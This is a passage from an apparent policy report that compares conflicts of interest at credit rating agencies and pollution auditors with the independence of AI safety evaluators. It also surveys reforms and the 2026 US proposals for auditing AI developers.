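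Brundage and colleagues report no comparable case in AI. They describe an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid damaging findings, because assessors need to stay on good terms with developers to get access to future models. Buck mentions developers "blackballing" an assessor as a risk, not as something that has happened. Buck thinks Redwood would regret losing its official relationships with developers but doesn't depend on them.

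These accounts include no case of a developer punishing an assessor for criticism, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A developer can decline to invite an assessor back, and a confidential contract may prevent the assessor from explaining what happened. METR's experience with Anthropic is better evidence, at least for that company. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic still gave it access to Mythos 5.1 and to internal data on automated research later that year. But METR is one of the best-known assessors, so dropping it would have attracted attention, and a smaller organisation with a harsh finding would have less protection.

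## Assessors who lower their standards to keep clients

Rating catering occurs when an assessor loosens its standards to win or keep clients. An assessor that caters gives a more favourable rating than it believes is right, whereas shopping works even if every assessor is honest. The two practices are connected, since an assessor has little reason to cater unless the client can go elsewhere. Requiring issuers to disclose every rating request would deter shopping but do much less against catering, because an investor who sees two published AAA ratings still can't tell whether one agency gave its grade only to match the other's.

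*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes two former Moody's managers who described the pressure to keep clients to a US government inquiry. Eric Kolchinsky, who had led the group rating CDOs of asset-backed securities, recalled refusing just one "particularly questionable deal". The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said underwriters were willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to win a disputed point.

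### When inflating a rating pays

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, worked out when an agency would give in. In their model, the agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. A bad rating therefore earns the agency nothing. If the agency calls a bad-looking investment good, it collects the fee, F. If investors find out, it loses R, the profit it would otherwise have made in future. With q as the chance of exposure, the agency inflates the rating when

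F > qR

A client can also promise more work or threaten to withhold it. If B is the future profit that the agency will get from this client only by giving a good rating, the condition becomes

F + B > qR

Suppose the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time, half of all investments are bad, and bad ones default 30% of the time. An investment that looks bad to the agency then has a 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% chance of defaulting. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, so q is also 24%. If the agency makes $500,000 on each rating, it stays honest only if exposure would cost it more than $500,000 / 0.24, or about $2.1 million.

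| Situation | F + B | q | Reputation loss needed to keep the agency honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deal | $0.5 million | 24% | $2.1 million |
| One deal, with ten more to follow | $5.5 million | 24% | $23 million |
| One deal in a boom, when bad investments default 6% of the time | $0.5 million | 4.8% | $10 million |
| Ten more deals to follow, in a boom | $5.5 million | 4.8% | $115 million |

In reality q is lower than in the model, because an agency can usually present a lie as an honest mistake.

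Booms also raise F. When more investors take ratings on trust, a good rating adds more to the price of a security, and the agency can charge more for it. The effect on R depends on how much of the boom is left, because an agency near the end has much less future profit to protect than one at the start. In a version of the model with two periods, an agency with a 24% chance of exposure inflates its ratings unless the second period matters at least about 4.2 times as much to it as the first.

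Large repeat clients raise B. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 banks had arranged 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a lot of business. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers got AAA ratings on a bigger share of each deal, and their securities lost more value when the market fell, especially those issued from 2004 onwards. A companion paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that investors had demanded higher interest from large issuers during the boom, so at least some of them suspected that the ratings were generous.

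Competition lowers F because a second good rating adds less to a security's price than the first, so two competing agencies must each charge less than a single one could. It also lowers R because each agency has less future profit to protect. In the two-period model these effects cancel out, so two agencies inflate their ratings under the same condition as one. Bolton and colleagues still think that one honest agency is better than two, because two give issuers a chance to shop. They also find that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates. Their condition leaves out B, which competition probably raises, since a client can credibly threaten to leave only if it has another agency to go to.

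### Different assumptions, same grade

Griffin and colleagues tested whether ratings shopping alone could explain the ratings of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, which included $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85% of that $1.8 trillion. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, the two agreed on 96.3% by value.

If the agencies were honest and issuers merely shopped, deals with two AAA ratings should have been safer than deals with one. Investors priced the deals as if this were true, demanding about 0.04 percentage points more interest when only one of the two agencies had rated a deal. The average deal had $547 million of AAA notes, so over seven years a second rating saved the issuer about $547 million × 0.0004 × 7 = $1.5 million, compared with a typical fee of about $500,000.

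The deals with two ratings were more likely to have an "event of default", a breach defined in the deal's contract, such as a missed interest payment. Deals with only one of the two ratings had about 0.37 times the odds of such a breach, after allowing for the year, the type of assets and the interest investors had demanded. The difference came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007.

This conflicts with Benmelech and Dlugosz's finding that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. They studied the securities inside CDOs, and their data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs' own tranches and followed downgrades until June 2010. But only 11% of their deals had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

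Their better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. S&P simulated the whole pool of assets, while Moody's treated it as a smaller number of unrelated assets. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by an average of 30.3%, and their estimates of correlation by 57.2%. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions into S&P's model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6% of the deal's total value. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases.

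The agencies reached the same grade by allowing larger AAA tranches than their models supported, as Griffin and Tang had already found at one agency. The new study linked these adjustments to the rival's model. When S&P's model supported a AAA tranche 10 points smaller than Moody's model did, S&P added about seven points to its own result. When Moody's model was stricter by 10 points, Moody's added about 3.5 points. The agencies didn't discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was likely to say.

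Honest agencies would have no reason to add more just because a rival was more lenient. An increase of one standard deviation in S&P's addition raised the odds of a worse downgrade by 93%. For Moody's, the figure was between 32% and 42%. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that Moody's model captured some real strength that S&P's missed, and S&P's analysts allowed for it by hand. If they had, the deals with large additions should have held up as well as the others. Where S&P had originally judged the assets riskier than Moody's had, S&P also usually cut its rating further than Moody's did, though this result weakened in one version of the calculation.

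S&P's adjustments also tended to be lower, and could be negative, when its model was more generous than Moody's, which is harder to interpret because S&P was under no pressure in those cases. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers designed their deals around Moody's model and S&P accepted the result. AAA tranches were on average 6.5 points away from the size Moody's model supported and 8.4 points away from the size S&P's supported, which fits this explanation. The researchers couldn't rule out every alternative, but ratings shopping alone doesn't explain why the adjustments depended on the rival's assumptions and predicted later downgrades. Investors seem not to have noticed the adjustments, because the interest they demanded was unrelated to them.

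### When a new rival arrives

For many years Moody's and S&P had little competition in rating company bonds. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched market interest rates less closely and became worse at predicting default. This timing makes competition a plausible cause but doesn't prove it, since Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were rising for other reasons.

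The head of Moody's, Raymond McDaniel, had made a similar argument in a 2007 memorandum, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). McDaniel suggested that competition might penalise high-quality ratings, because issuers want high grades and investors don't want downgrades. As head of a dominant agency, McDaniel had an obvious interest in this view, but was writing about a weakness in the company's own business.

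Competition has improved assessments in other markets. An earlier draft by Griffin and colleagues cites two examples. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that the quality of insurance companies' ratings improved after a new agency entered the market. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition made stock analysts less biased towards optimism. The companies that analysts write about don't usually pay them, so an analyst has less to lose by writing a harsh report. A sound insurer may also want a strict rating, since a lenient one wouldn't distinguish it from weaker rivals.

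The evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did. DBRS seems to have rated fairly leniently to win business, though pressure from regulators weakened any such tendency.

Standards can also change after a scandal. Owlett (2016), a student, repeated the CDO study with deals from after the financial crisis and found that deals with two ratings now had fewer downgrades than deals with one. The agencies may have become stricter because they were more likely to be exposed, or issuers may have learned to consult them informally before asking for a rating.

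### What AI evaluators depend on

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access to a developer's models. METR was unpaid for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, so F was zero, but it needed Anthropic's permission to study the model before release and will need permission again for later models. This access is part of B, and donors can't replace it as they can a lost fee.

Commercial testers may depend on developers for both money and access. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a tester can't easily replace a lost client. For a company such as Apollo Research, the risk depends partly on how much of its income comes from the developers it assesses. Government institutes don't need the fees, but they also rely on developers for early access when the law doesn't guarantee it.

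Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they evaluate. Donations had helped to fund assessors, but Koivula and Tlaie considered them unpredictable and too small to support a larger industry. Both were fellows at organisations that work on AI risk, so they were arguing for a kind of oversight their own field favours.

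Koivula and Tlaie also described how individual staff could have a conflict of interest. Many people with the right skills have worked for AI developers and may still own shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator with $3 million of a developer's shares would lose $150,000 if a bad finding lowered the price by 5%. Others may hope to work for the developer later. An employer can ban shareholdings fairly easily, but it can't tell which staff are thinking about their next job.

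Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Dave and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when people with a conflict of interest should step aside. An evaluator paid the same whatever it finds has no reason to be lenient to protect its fee. But the developer can still decide whether to hire it again, so it still has a reason to be lenient to win future work.

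Strictness can also attract clients. A developer with strong evidence that its model is safe gains more from a strict evaluator's approval, much as a financially sound insurer gains more from a strict agency's rating. This works only if readers know which evaluators are strict and the developer expects to pass.

### A simulated evaluator that sells its services

Dave and colleagues used their simulation of the AI industry to study an evaluator that depends on developers for money. They made the evaluator a company that charged for each submission. Developers could test several versions of a model in a month and keep the best score. Those that paid also learned much about how new benchmarks would weight different abilities.

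The researchers made two such runs in which language models made the decisions, and compared each with a run with the same starting conditions but no fees. In both, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened by about 0.01, on a scale where abilities run from 0 to 1. Developers' average spending on safety fell by about one percentage point. One developer, Apex, gained about eight points of market share while cutting its own safety spending by about two points.

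Two runs can't establish much. If fees had no effect and the gap were equally likely to widen or narrow, it would widen in both runs a quarter of the time. The results also changed when fixed rules, rather than language models, made the decisions. The market became less concentrated in both language-model runs but more concentrated on average in 30 rule-based ones, though the rule-based result could easily have been chance.

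The wider gap is also nearly built into the simulation. A developer that keeps the best of ten noisy scores will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, even if nobody behaves differently. The researchers removed the usual delay in reporting scores to make this effect as large as possible.

The simulated evaluator sells extra attempts and inside information but never lowers its standards, so the experiment is closer to paid shopping than to catering. The evaluator has no competitors to lose clients to and no reputation that affects whether people trust its scores, so the simulation can't show whether fear of exposure would outweigh the wish to keep a client.

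### Whether reputation can discipline AI assessors

Default rates eventually show whether a rating agency graded ordinary bonds correctly. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 unrelated bonds as having a 1% chance of default, when the true figure is 3%. About 30 will default instead of 10, which would happen by bad luck less than one time in a million. This check works less well for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), whose tranches mostly fail together in a downturn. The agencies could therefore inflate CDO ratings for years before the results exposed them.

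Later events are even less likely to expose AI evaluators who lower their standards. A model they wrongly clear may never cause harm, because nobody tries to misuse it or its safeguards hold. If it does help someone build a weapon, investigators may not be able to trace the weapon back to the model. Suppose each wrongly cleared model has a 2% chance of causing traceable harm before a newer model replaces it. If an evaluator wrongly cleared ten such models, there would still be an 82% chance that none of them caused traceable harm.

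A lenient evaluator might also be exposed only by a catastrophe. The threat of losing its reputation might deter it from leniency, but a small firm can't lose more than it is worth, however great the harm. Suppose an evaluator is worth $20 million and expects $2 million in further profit from a client if it gives a favourable result. Even if exposure would destroy it, the firm has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

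Outsiders can raise the chance that a lax evaluation is discovered without waiting for an accident. Once a model is public, other researchers can test it and may find abilities that the first evaluator missed. This is easiest with models that anyone can download. For other models, they usually can't repeat tests on a version without safeguards, and the evaluator can attribute a different result to better tools or more time.

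Griffin and colleagues could detect catering only because they had the agencies' assumptions, their final ratings and the record of later downgrades. They recommended that agencies publish their assumptions, methods and fees, and especially any discretionary adjustments. AI evaluators could similarly record their estimate of a model's abilities before discussing the model with its developer, and publish that estimate alongside the final finding. Readers could then see whether findings usually moved in the developer's favour, even if none of the models ever caused harm.

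The assessment business is also young. If new laws increase demand for evaluations, an evaluator caught misleading the public now could lose many years of work. In the condition, R is large compared with today's fees, as it is for a rating agency at the start of a boom. This gives evaluators more reason to be honest, but only if someone is likely to notice dishonesty.

The condition also assumes that an assessor cares only about money. Many AI evaluators are non-profits whose staff took the job because they worry about dangerous models. If such an evaluator puts a value D on not clearing a dangerous model, it inflates a finding only when F + B > qR + D, so it may stay honest even if it could never be caught. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, which fits this kind of evaluator better than one trying to please a developer that gives it access. Donors who care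 about AI risk may also reward alarming findings, which would bias an evaluator toward overstating risk.

But a safety mission also makes access more valuable. Staff who believe their work on future models will prevent serious harm might soften one finding to keep that access. They would have no financial motive, so rules on fees and shareholdings wouldn't stop them.

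## What reforms of rating agencies and auditors achieved

After the financial crisis, lawmakers in the United States and Europe made rating agencies disclose more and tried to make banks and investors less dependent on ratings, but issuers still choose and pay their raters. The best test of changing that arrangement comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Sharing deal data with rival agencies

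Since 2010, US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17g-5 has let rival agencies see the information behind a structured deal's rating. The agency that a bank hires must list the deal on a password-protected website, and the bank must post everything it gives that agency. Any other registered agency can then publish its own rating. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, this may make it harder for a bank to press the hired agency for a high rating, because a rival's lower rating could expose an inflated one. In the catering condition, the rule would raise q, the chance of exposure.

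Few unsolicited ratings followed the SEC's Rule 17g-5. *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?*, a blog post by the software vendor Intralinks, reports that the SEC could not identify any published under the rule in ten years. A manager at the rating agency Morningstar also described them as scarce in National Mortgage News' *Unsolicited Ratings Encouraged More in Theory than in Practice*. Agencies published more comments on one another's ratings, but often based them on public data, so the rule may not have been the reason.

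A rival agency that uses the shared data has to do the work of a full rating without a fee, and it may annoy a bank that could hire it next time. If it uses the data regularly, it must also rate at least 10% of the securities it looks up (DFIN, 2023). An agency that wanted to screen 200 securities for the worst ratings would therefore have to rate at least 20 of them. The cost of sharing the data is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the SEC puts it at about $14.1 million a year for some 1,480 new deals and 9,250 older ones.

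In 2012, Credit Suisse dropped Fitch from a mortgage deal because Fitch was more critical than two of its rivals. Fitch published its analysis anyway. Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict* treated this as an exception, noting that agencies rarely disagreed in public despite the rule.

The rule may also have helped less visibly, because a bank can no longer give one agency a more favorable account than another. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*, Fitch's head of structured finance, Kevin Duignan, said that all the agencies now got the same information and knew it. The rule may deter some inflated ratings too, though probably far fewer if nobody carries out the threat for ten years.

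### Publishing the rating method

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, led the SEC to adopt further rules for rating agencies in 2014. Agencies must explain the main assumptions behind each rating and keep their sales staff out of rating decisions. Issuers must also publish the findings of any outside check they commission on the assets in a deal (SEC, 2014).

Publishing a rating method lets inspectors check ratings against it. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) describes a larger agency that had set a rating without applying any published method. One of the three biggest agencies had used incorrect or outdated material several times in papers for its rating committee.

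The SEC has also punished such departures. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay the SEC $58 million and to stop rating the main type of commercial mortgage deal for a year. The SEC had found that S&P used an easier method in 2011 than the one it described to the public. In 2020, Kroll, a newer agency, paid $2 million for failing to follow rating standards, and Morningstar paid more in a separate case, according to National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis*. Kroll's penalty equaled about four times the $500,000 that agencies typically charged to rate a CDO before the crisis.

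These cases are evidence that the rules help inspectors catch departures. They don't show whether departures have become rarer, because there is no comparable count from before 2010. An agency can also follow a published method that is too lenient. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* reports that at least one agency did too little to keep concerns about market share from influencing how it developed its methods. Once a method is public, arrangers can also design deals to fit it, as they did with S&P's CDO software.

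### Adding competitors

Even before the crisis, American lawmakers hoped that more rating agencies would produce better ratings. A 2006 law made it easier for agencies to register, and ten had done so by the end of 2012. Several newcomers began to rate commercial mortgage securities, which are backed by loans on property such as offices and hotels.

Flynn and Ghent, in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied these newcomers at a time when strictness might have been profitable, because the established agencies had very poor reputations and inflating ratings would have brought in little extra fee income. The newcomers nevertheless gave higher ratings than the established agencies, particularly to interest-only tranches, which receive interest from the pool but no principal. Flynn and Ghent also found what they call suggestive evidence that the established agencies' ratings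 became more generous as newcomers gained market share in a type of product.

Some of the gap between newcomers and established agencies may come from ratings shopping, since a bank is more likely to publish a newcomer's rating when it is high. But a later change at DBRS, a smaller agency, fits the finding on interest-only tranches. In 2017, DBRS downgraded a group of AAA-rated interest-only tranches, mostly issued between 2014 and 2016, after deciding to look more closely at the bonds they depended on. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) quotes a DBRS executive as saying investors had not been trading them as if they deserved the top grade. The ratings may therefore have misled few traders, but they could still have reduced the capital that some buyers had to hold.

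An earlier study of the same market, Cohen and Manuszak's *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market* (2013), reached a similar conclusion using deals from 2002 to 2007, when Fitch was the challenger. Where Fitch had a larger market share or was more likely to be hired, a smaller layer of junior claims protected the senior tranches. Becker and Milbourn had found that standards also declined for company bonds. Adding competitors that depend on the same clients thus seems to have made ratings less strict in several settings.

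### Ratings that investors pay for

Egan-Jones, a small American rating agency, built its business by selling ratings to investors, whereas S&P is paid by issuers. Han Xia tested whether Egan-Jones put pressure on S&P. *A Re-Examination of Rating Shopping and Catering using Post-Crisis Data on CDOs* (Owlett, 2016) reports that Xia found S&P's ratings of a company became more informative and responded more to changes in its credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the company.

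Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, so other changes at those companies could explain part of the improvement. If it tended to pick companies whose finances were changing quickly, S&P would have had more to respond to anyway. In another study, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its ratings.

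Xia's result supports having an investor-paid agency alongside issuer-paid ones, but it doesn't show that the whole industry could be investor-paid. Subscribers can pass ratings on to people who haven't paid, and investors whose capital requirements depend on ratings don't always want accurate ones.

### The Franken amendment

Senator Al Franken proposed that a public board, rather than the bank, choose which agency gave a structured security its first rating, so that agencies could not expect more work in return for leniency. The Senate passed his amendment in May 2010, but the final version of Dodd-Frank replaced it with a study.

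Under that law, the SEC had to examine whether a neutral body could assign agencies to deals. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to set up such a system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors and the public better. The SEC's report of December 2012 compared assignment with a modified Rule 17g-5 and with other ways of paying agencies, according to Orrick. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before deciding how to proceed. The SEC's report recommended only a meeting of supporters and critics, which took place in May 2013, and no assignment system followed.

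Critics argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might think the government backed the ratings. Supporters replied that agencies already had little reason to be accurate when clients could replace them. The SEC could have tested these arguments by assigning agencies to a random half of new deals and comparing later downgrades, but it did not.

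### Assigning auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

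The existing system already had safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

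- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had stayed under the old system. The auditors' reports on dust and soot from boiler chimneys were far from accurate. Auditors placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, and the engineers found 59%.

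Duflo and colleagues could attribute the bunching in the auditors' reports to false reporting because the engineers' readings did not bunch below the limit. Plants have little reason to clean up more than the law requires, so they might have aimed for the limit, but then the engineers' readings would have bunched below it too.

| Measure, across all pollutants | Old system | Change under the new system |
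|---|---|---|
| Excess of auditors' readings just below the limit, compared with engineers' readings | 27 percentage points | Down 69% |
| Excess of auditors' readings anywhere within the limit | 29 percentage points | Down about 80% |
| Actual pollution | – | Down 0.21 standard deviations |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors signing up.

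The finding on pollution is less certain than the one on reporting. The researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affected the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

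Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, after allowing for trends, so this part probably had an effect of its own. The others may depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can gain clients by being lenient even when someone occasionally checks the work.

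The Gujarat experiment also had advantages that finance lacks. An engineer could repeat a pollution reading within weeks, whereas a rating may take years to prove wrong. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. The money in the central fund was raised for the study, so a permanent system would need another source.

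### Relying less on ratings

Regulators can also reduce the reward for a high rating. Section 939A of Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness, as CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* describes. If a AAA rating no longer reduces the capital a bank must hold, the bank has less reason to prefer AAA securities.

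American insurers provide a partial test of this idea. Their state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). After the crisis, the NAIC stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for many mortgage securities and instead hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses. *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013), by Bo Becker and Marcus Opp, found that insurers needed far less capital than under the old system.

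The new formula counted only losses beyond those an insurer had already recognised in its accounts. If a bond had a face value of $100 and an expected loss of $30, an insurer that valued it at $70 needed to hold little capital against it. Neutral assessors removed the issuer's influence over the loss estimate, but the regulator could still choose a lenient formula.

### Making agencies liable

Dodd-Frank also exposed agencies to lawsuits over ratings that issuers quoted in certain sales documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote them. This threatened to halt public sales of asset-backed securities, because SEC rules required the documents to include the ratings. The SEC then let issuers leave the ratings out, so the new liability had little chance to work as Congress intended. Orrick reported that a U.S. House committee voted to repeal the provision in July 2011.

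*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the law passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The study can't separate the effects of liability from those of the law's other provisions, but it illustrates a risk of punishing agencies only for being too generous. An agency can protect itself by lowering all its ratings without making them more accurate.

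### Whether shopping persists

Since 2013, the European Union has required issuers of structured securities to obtain at least two ratings. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, looked for the effects in the prices of 12,469 European tranches. They compared the interest that investors demanded in 1998–2007 and 2014–2018, after allowing for differences such as credit rating, size and country.

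Before the crisis, tranches with more than one rating paid about 19% less interest above the benchmark than tranches with a single rating. After the reform, this gap almost disappeared, but tranches with three ratings still paid about 26% less than those with two. Karimov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that investors suspected some issuers of hiding a third, worse rating. Among AAA tranches, having more than one rating still lowered the interest by about 17%.

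These prices are indirect evidence of shopping. Investors may value a third opinion, or the issuers of safer deals may be more willing to pay for one. The researchers also counted only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so a tranche rated by Fitch and DBRS would appear to have a single rating.

The evidence that catering declined has similar limits. Before the crisis, investors demanded about 19% more on tranches whose ratings agreed, as if they suspected one agency of matching the other. After the reform, that penalty disappeared, and the share of tranches with matching ratings fell from around 85% to 75%. But when the researchers compared pairs of similar tranches, they found no significant penalty in either period. They also can't tell whether the new rules or the shock of the crisis changed investors' views.

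American deals show more direct signs of ratings shopping. In 2014, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs sought preliminary opinions from several agencies on a $1 billion property deal, then hired only Kroll to rate some of the riskier bonds. Kroll downgraded those bonds in 2017, as ThinkAdvisor reported. A buyer would have wanted to know what the other agencies thought, though the downgrade doesn't prove that Kroll had been too lenient in 2014.

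Owlett found that 59% of post-crisis AAA CDO tranches by value had ratings from both S&P and Moody's, down from about 85% before the crisis. Compared with tranches rated by both agencies, those rated only by S&P were 1.8 times as likely to be downgraded, and those rated only by Moody's were 3.9 times as likely. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern. If banks now sound out agencies informally, there is no rejected rating to disclose.

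### Private ratings for insurers

Ratings shopping may also have moved to private ratings, which only the issuer and the investors see. American life insurers hold many loans and bonds rated this way. Section 939A applies only to federal agencies, so the states can still use these ratings to set insurers' capital requirements. Raising the rating of a $100 million bond by three notches, from BB to BBB, cuts the basic capital charge from about $4.5 million to about $1.5 million, so the buyer and the issuer can both want a generous rating.

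In a report that drew wide attention in 2025, NAIC staff found that private ratings of 109 securities were on average nearly three notches higher than the staff's own assessments. The gap is large, but the sample was small compared with the more than 8,000 privately rated securities that insurers held at the time. The NAIC later took the report down to clarify its analysis. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also warned in 2025 that insurers' growing use of smaller agencies could lead to inflated assessments.

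Kroll, one of the main private raters, says it uses the same methods for private and public ratings. An agency may be right even when the NAIC's assessment is lower, because the NAIC's staff may be too cautious or know less about the borrower. Default records would be better evidence, but many of these investments are recent. Since the start of 2026, the NAIC has been able to challenge a rating at least three notches above its own assessment. This power resembles Gujarat's spot checks, although the insurer and issuer still choose the agency.

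### Ranking the reforms

The table ranks the reforms by the strength of the evidence about their effects, whether those effects were good or bad.

| Rank | Reform | Best evidence | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central payment and spot checks together | Randomised experiment at 473 plants | Much more honest reports and probably less pollution |
| 2 | More agencies paid by issuers | Several studies of different products and periods | Looser ratings |
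| 3 | An investor-paid rival | Ratings before and after Egan-Jones entered | More accurate ratings from S&P |
| 4 | Two compulsory ratings | Prices before and after the European reform | Possibly less catering, with signs of continued shopping |
| 5 | Greater liability | Company ratings before and after Dodd-Frank | More caution and less information |
| 6 | Sharing data with rivals | Reports on how agencies used the rule | Few unsolicited ratings, with an unknown deterrent effect |
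| 7 | Publishing methods | Inspections and penalties | Some departures caught, with an unknown effect on accuracy |
| 8 | Removing ratings from regulation | One change in insurance rules | Lower capital requirements, with an unknown effect on shopping |

No financial regulator appears to have tried all the Gujarat reforms together. Finance could copy the spot checks without waiting for defaults if a second team re-rated a random sample of deals soon after the first rating. Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams at one agency suggests such checks would have been useful before the crisis.

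## Who picks, pays and licenses AI evaluators

Rating agencies kept the issuer-pays model through a decade of reform, and the main American arrangement for AI audits has begun with the same model. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to hire an independent auditor to assess whether its internal controls were working, and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

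The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before it has to finish the standards that the auditor will check. The audits have no deadline.

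This accord can be compared with other arrangements by who selects, pays and licenses the assessor, who sees the findings, and what a company gains by passing. Under the accord, the company selects and pays the assessor, nobody licenses the assessor, and the findings go to the company's own board. The company therefore has ample opportunity to shop for a lenient assessor, and assessors have a reason to relax their standards to win its business. But a pass has no legal value, so a company gains less from a lenient assessor than it would if passing brought legal benefits.

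### From one draft to three rival bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, which drew much of the opposition.

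Independent verification organizations (IVOs), government-licensed private bodies that check developers against set standards, would have done the work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have licensed them. An IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat would have notified the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then have asked a court to intervene. Fathom is a nonprofit that drafts model laws for IVOs, so it has an interest in their success.

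In July, Obernolte turned the parts about advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that, under this bill and similar ones, developers would typically select and pay the IVO themselves. Licensing would keep out unqualified assessors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one.

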